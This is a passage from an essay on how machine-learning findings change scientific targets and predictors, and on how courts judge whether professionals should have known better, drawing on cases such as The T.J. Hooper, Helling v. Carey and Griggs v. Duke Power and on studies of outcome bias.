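Champion also thinks that Ratti and Boge count too few kinds of novelty, and she adds several that don't require new concepts. *Surprise* overturns a belief, as when a search program designed a quantum optics experiment that entangled light in ten dimensions although physicists had expected at most nine. *Blindness reduction* makes people less uncertain about whether an idea is worth pursuing. She puts the aftershock study in this category. *Eliminating deep ignorance* makes people aware of a true claim they had never considered, and her example is the mug shot study. By these standards, move 37 was a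 surprise and the slurred heartbeat eliminated some deep ignorance.

Her last kind is learning that is independent of *local theory*, the theory that defines or explains the particular thing under study. This seems the right test, as fair umpires show. Ratti is right that people need some theory to check an unexpected result, but it need not be the theory that the result contradicts. For example, recording a death requires medical knowledge but no theory about ejection fraction. Ratti's pessimism is more justified where the only available check relies on the disputed theory, as when radiologists read a scan for the kinds of damage they already recognise.

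Some of the disagreement is over what counts as "strong". Champion is more cautious about Ratti's highest level, new concepts. She finds it plausible that networks form something like concepts, but is less certain that these lead to greater changes in science, because people still have to interpret them. The unnamed ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero fit this description.

### The seven cases side by side

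| Case | What stayed fixed | What changed | Who or what prompted the change | Umpire | Can people recognise the new factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Winning | Rules of thumb about good moves | Programs' own play | Results of games | Partly |
| ECG | Sudden cardiac death as the target | A predictor | A network, whose finding researchers then described | Death certificates and records of arrhythmia | The slur, but not most of what the model uses |
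| Bail | The judge's decision as the target | Known predictors of that decision | A network, with online viewers naming the features | Decisions in unused cases | Two features, but not most of what the network uses |
| Test answers | The problems to solve | Individual labels and tests | Models' answers and flags, and human reviewers | The question itself, worked out afresh | Yes |
| Knee X-rays | The aim of explaining knee pain | The target, from grade to pain | Researchers | None yet that is fair to both | No |
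| Health-care need | The aim of helping the sickest patients | The target, from cost to illness | Researchers | Laboratory tests and blood pressure | Yes |
| Feeds and assistants | The stated aim of giving users what they value | The target, from one sign of approval to another | Company staff and outside researchers | None that everyone accepts | Yes |

In the first four rows, people kept the goal or the target, and a program's output helped show them what to change. In the last three, people replaced the target themselves. This fits how supervised learning works, because a model cannot reject the labels it learns from. The benchmark models could contradict an answer key because they had learned their mathematics and programming elsewhere. A model trained on the faulty keys would have been more likely to repeat their errors.

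Understanding a measure is different from having evidence for it. Doctors can't say what most of the ECG score consists of, but they can count how many of the patients it rates as high-risk die. Everybody understands clicks and five-star ratings, but that hasn't settled which one YouTube should use. An explanation is still valuable because it can suggest where a measure will fail, but it can't replace a separate outcome against which both measures can be tested.

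All seven cases attracted attention because somebody claimed a discovery, so the table also does not show how often machine learning leads to findings like these. Researchers could realistically get better evidence for the knee case, but for social media feeds, people would first have to agree on what a trial should measure.

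## What newly found factors and outcomes change in judging decisions

When researchers find a better predictor or target, people who relied on the old one may not deserve blame. Suppose a cardiologist examined a man in 2015, found a normal ejection fraction and sent him home, and the man died suddenly a month later. His ECG had the slurred wave that researchers described in 2026. A doctor who knew about the slur might have ordered more tests, but no doctor knew about it in 2015, so sending the man home may have been reasonable even though he died.

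### Judging a decision by its result

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

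The physician had the same information in both versions. The man could expect ten more years without the operation and 15 with it. Even if the 15 years applies only to survivors, the average with the operation is 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, so operating was the better choice in terms of years of life, regardless of the outcome.

The gap was widest for a physician who chose between two tests that were equally good overall. The students rated the choice at −0.07 if the operation that followed succeeded and −1.30 if it failed. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the bias.

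In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64, though the confidence interval was wide (0.21 to 1.08).

Outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that we often don't know what the decision-maker knew, and a bad outcome is then some evidence of warning signs. We can also use outcomes to estimate the probabilities for similar decisions in future. Deaths among thousands of patients are therefore good evidence about whom cardiologists should test next, though one death is weak evidence that a particular cardiologist chose badly.

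Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that an answer key made of outcomes "measures the wrong thing", because results depend partly on luck and the key may reflect information the decision-maker lacked. He allows that outcomes could serve as a measure under strong assumptions, for instance that people have the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. His alternative is to check whether a person's choices fit together. He assumes that

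probability of choosing option i ∝ exp(α × EU(i))

where EU(i) is the option's expected utility, its average value given the person's own beliefs and preferences. If α is 0, the person chooses at random. If there are two options and one is better by one unit, a person with an α of 2 picks it 88 per cent of the time.

This measure doesn't require a set of correct answers, but it can't detect an outdated belief. A cardiologist who thought only ejection fraction mattered, and always acted on that belief, would have a high α. Deciding whether he should have known that other factors mattered requires a standard for what professionals ought to know, and courts have had to develop one.

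### When a professional should have known

In March 1928 two tugs towed coal barges north from Norfolk, Virginia, and a barge from each tow sank after a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Four other tows had taken shelter, and several of their masters had heard a forecast that morning. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of one of the two tugs said he would have taken shelter if he had received a report like it.

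The tugs' owner had followed ordinary practice in not supplying radios, since few shipping companies did. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) ruled that this was no defence. He wrote that reasonable care is usually what most people in a trade do, but that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide what care is required.

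The facts made this an easy case. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, its use was obvious, and one company already equipped its tugs with them. Hand noted that there was no settled custom, so he didn't need to overrule one. The slurred heartbeat is a harder case. A cardiologist can measure it cheaply, but no trial has shown which treatment should follow, so it is hard to say what a careful doctor would have done differently.

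In *Helling v. Carey*, the Supreme Court of Washington State overruled a settled medical custom. Barbara Helling had seen two ophthalmologists for years about her contact lenses. They first measured her eye pressure in 1968, when she was 32. By then she had lost nearly all her peripheral vision to glaucoma, which she had probably had for at least ten years. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Writing for the court, Justice Hunter (1974) held that the doctors were still negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and the one patient in 25,000 deserved the same protection as older people.

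The court's figures also show why the profession set the testing age at 40. Testing 25,000 people over 40, of whom 2 to 3 per cent have glaucoma, would find 500 to 750 cases, compared with one case among 25,000 younger people. If, hypothetically, 2 per cent of healthy young people had high readings, finding that one case would also produce about 500 false alarms. The judges saw only the one unlucky patient, which invites outcome bias.

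Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, makes several objections. The test can scratch the eye. High eye pressure doesn't always mean glaucoma, and low pressure doesn't rule it out. Many other tests, including blood counts and electrocardiograms, are also simple, cheap and safe, so doctors might order all of them to protect themselves. A Wisconsin court had recently treated a 1 per cent risk from a drug as too remote to make a doctor liable, and that risk was 250 times the one in *Helling*.

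Peizer also thinks medical custom deserves more respect than business custom, because profit often determines what businesses customarily do. That is a reasonable presumption, but the health-care algorithm shows that money can influence medical practice too.

Justice Utter agreed that Helling should win but was uneasy about calling doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He preferred to say that an innocent patient should not have to bear the loss. This approach compensates the patient for a bad outcome without pretending that the decision was bad. Peizer replies that courts would then struggle to decide which bad results deserve compensation, for example when a doctor takes a calculated risk to prevent something worse.

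In 1975 the state legislature tried to undo the decision by requiring patients to prove that a doctor lacked the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". According to LexPlug's *Gates v. Jensen Case Brief*, the state's Supreme Court later read this statute narrowly and kept the *Helling* standard. The court also ruled that patients have a right to know about abnormalities a doctor finds and about further tests available. This right may suit an uncertain sign like the slur better than a duty to treat, because the patient can help decide whether to look further.

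Most courts gave more weight to custom, but Peizer explains that even under the traditional rule, a jury could find an accepted practice negligent if other doctors testified that it was inadequate. A new finding could therefore influence a court's decision once enough specialists accepted it. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers whose summaries of the law many American courts consult, approved a statement of malpractice law that relies less on custom and more on what doctors regard as competent care.

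### When software becomes the better diagnostician

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once machine-learning software is demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, existing malpractice law will require its use. Patients would sue hospitals that relied on human diagnosis, and a doctor who overrode the software would take a serious legal risk.

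That risk could distort decisions. In a made-up example of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses, the software is right 950 times and the doctor 900 times.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 870 | 80 | 950 |
| Software wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The doctor and the software disagree in 110 cases. The software is right in 80 of them and the doctor in 30, so a doctor who knows nothing more about a disputed case should follow the software. But in some of the 30, the doctor may have good grounds for confidence, such as something the patient mentioned. A jury will mostly hear about overrides that went wrong, so a cautious doctor may stop overriding the software altogether, which would leave the patients in those 30 cases worse off.

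Froomkin and colleagues worry more about what happens later. If hospitals employ fewer specialists, fewer people will be able to check the software or produce the diagnoses used to train later versions. If software also chooses treatments, similar patients will all get the same treatment, and the records will contain little evidence that another would have worked better. This is a form of the selective-labels problem, because the software's choices determine which outcomes are recorded. They propose making meaningful participation by a doctor part of the legal standard of care, although they concede this would be expensive.

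*The T.J. Hooper* makes the prediction about liability plausible, but the events after *Helling* show that a legislature may intervene. The argument also depends on what the software does better, because a model that predicted medical bills perfectly would not be better at identifying who needs care.

Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, note that liability is especially complex when nobody can explain the software's recommendation. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for their decisions and should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. Such an explanation is easier to give for the part of the ECG network's score that comes from a slurred wave than for the rest of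 the score.

### Factors that predict but may not be used

A professional may also be at fault for using a factor that predicts well. In *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) give the example of recruitment, where an employer should leave out gender and sexual orientation however useful that information is. They also argue that people need a meaningful way to challenge decisions about them. A defendant can't do much about a score if no one can tell him what produced it, whereas he can dispute a judge's claim that he missed an earlier court date.

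Courts have sometimes accepted less than a full explanation. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though the company kept its formula secret. The court also ruled that the score must not determine the sentence.

American employment law also limits the use of factors that look neutral. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants far more often than white ones. The Supreme Court held the requirements illegal, even if the company meant no harm, because the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. Congress later wrote this rule into statute, though in 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

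Whether a test is related to the job depends on how the employer measures performance. Suppose the firm that hires repair technicians has two entrance tests, with these made-up correlations:

| | Reading test | Wiring test |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with training-course grade | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Correlation with inspected repairs | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The firm can defend the reading test but will have trouble defending the wiring test if the target is the course grade. The reverse is true if the target is inspected repairs. If the reading test also excludes more Black applicants, then with the same test and the same applicants, the firm's choice of target could decide whether it is breaking the law.

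In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court did not accept that a company's hiring tests were valid because their scores matched supervisors' rankings, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), it accepted a verbal test for police recruits because the scores were related to performance in the training course. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that the test should relate to the job itself. A study showing that course grades predict police work poorly would strengthen his case, but the researchers would first have to define good police work.

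### Who may change the target

One view is that measured outcomes should correct experts' habits. Meehl's comparisons and the evidence that judges respond to defendants' faces both support this view. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that developers often discard experts' judgements when a recorded outcome is available, partly because they believe the outcome is more reliable. This is often sensible if everyone agrees on the goal. Ophthalmologists and their patients both want to preserve sight, so evidence about who goes blind is a good reason to revise the rules for testing.

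*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) takes the opposing view that choosing what a model should predict is a policy decision, which no amount of accuracy can justify. It criticizes systems that predict what individuals will do and use those predictions to make decisions about them. Even if a model predicted perfectly who would miss court, for example, that would not show that jail is a better response than a text message reminder. The paper argues that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful.

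When the target involves a trade-off between aims, as in bail, a judge may care about things that it leaves out. Choosing the target then seems to be a job for legislators or the courts, not for a vendor who picks missed court dates because they are easy to predict. But leaving the choice to experts doesn't avoid the problem. Judges also weigh the risk of flight against the defendant's family life, and two judges may weigh them differently. They usually don't publish how much weight they give each, so the public has less to dispute than it would with a written target.

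The remedy that De-Arteaga and colleagues tried on the child-abuse hotline, keeping the experts' judgement where they consistently agree, is a compromise between these views. The hotline's data record only one worker's decision about each call, so the researchers have to infer agreement:

1. They train a model to predict whether a worker would send someone to investigate.
2. For each prediction, they estimate how much each worker's past decisions influenced it.
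3. If the model is confident and its prediction reflects many workers' decisions, they use the predicted decision as the label.
4. Otherwise they use the recorded outcome, whether the child went into foster care.
5. They train the final model on this mixture of labels.

The second step matters because workers on night shifts may get different calls, so a confident prediction about those calls might reflect one person's habits. The method also helps when workers always make the same decision, because there may then be no outcomes to learn from.

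Experts can share a mistake, as in *Helling*, where almost all ophthalmologists agreed that they should not test young patients. A model trained this way would have learned not to test them either. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the inferred agreement treats demographic groups differently, but say this check is not conclusive. In practice, a manager who knows the field has to decide whether to trust the agreement.

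Changing the target can also change what people try to achieve, even if they still make the final decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Green and Chen (2021) as evidence that decision tools can shift the criteria people apply. Green and Chen asked members of the public to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. Seeing a risk score changed both how accurately they estimated risk and how much weight they gave it. In the loans task, people became more cautious and gave less aid. Experienced judges and loan officers might react differently, but the result means a more accurate score doesn't guarantee a better decision.

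A score for the risk of foster placement could gradually lead workers on the child-abuse hotline to ask only whether a child will be removed from home. They might then miss families who need less drastic help, and parents might come to see every visit as a threat to take their children. To check whether workers are missing these families, an agency could have reviewers who can't see the scores identify calls about them. It could then compare how many of those calls led to a visit before and after it introduced the score.
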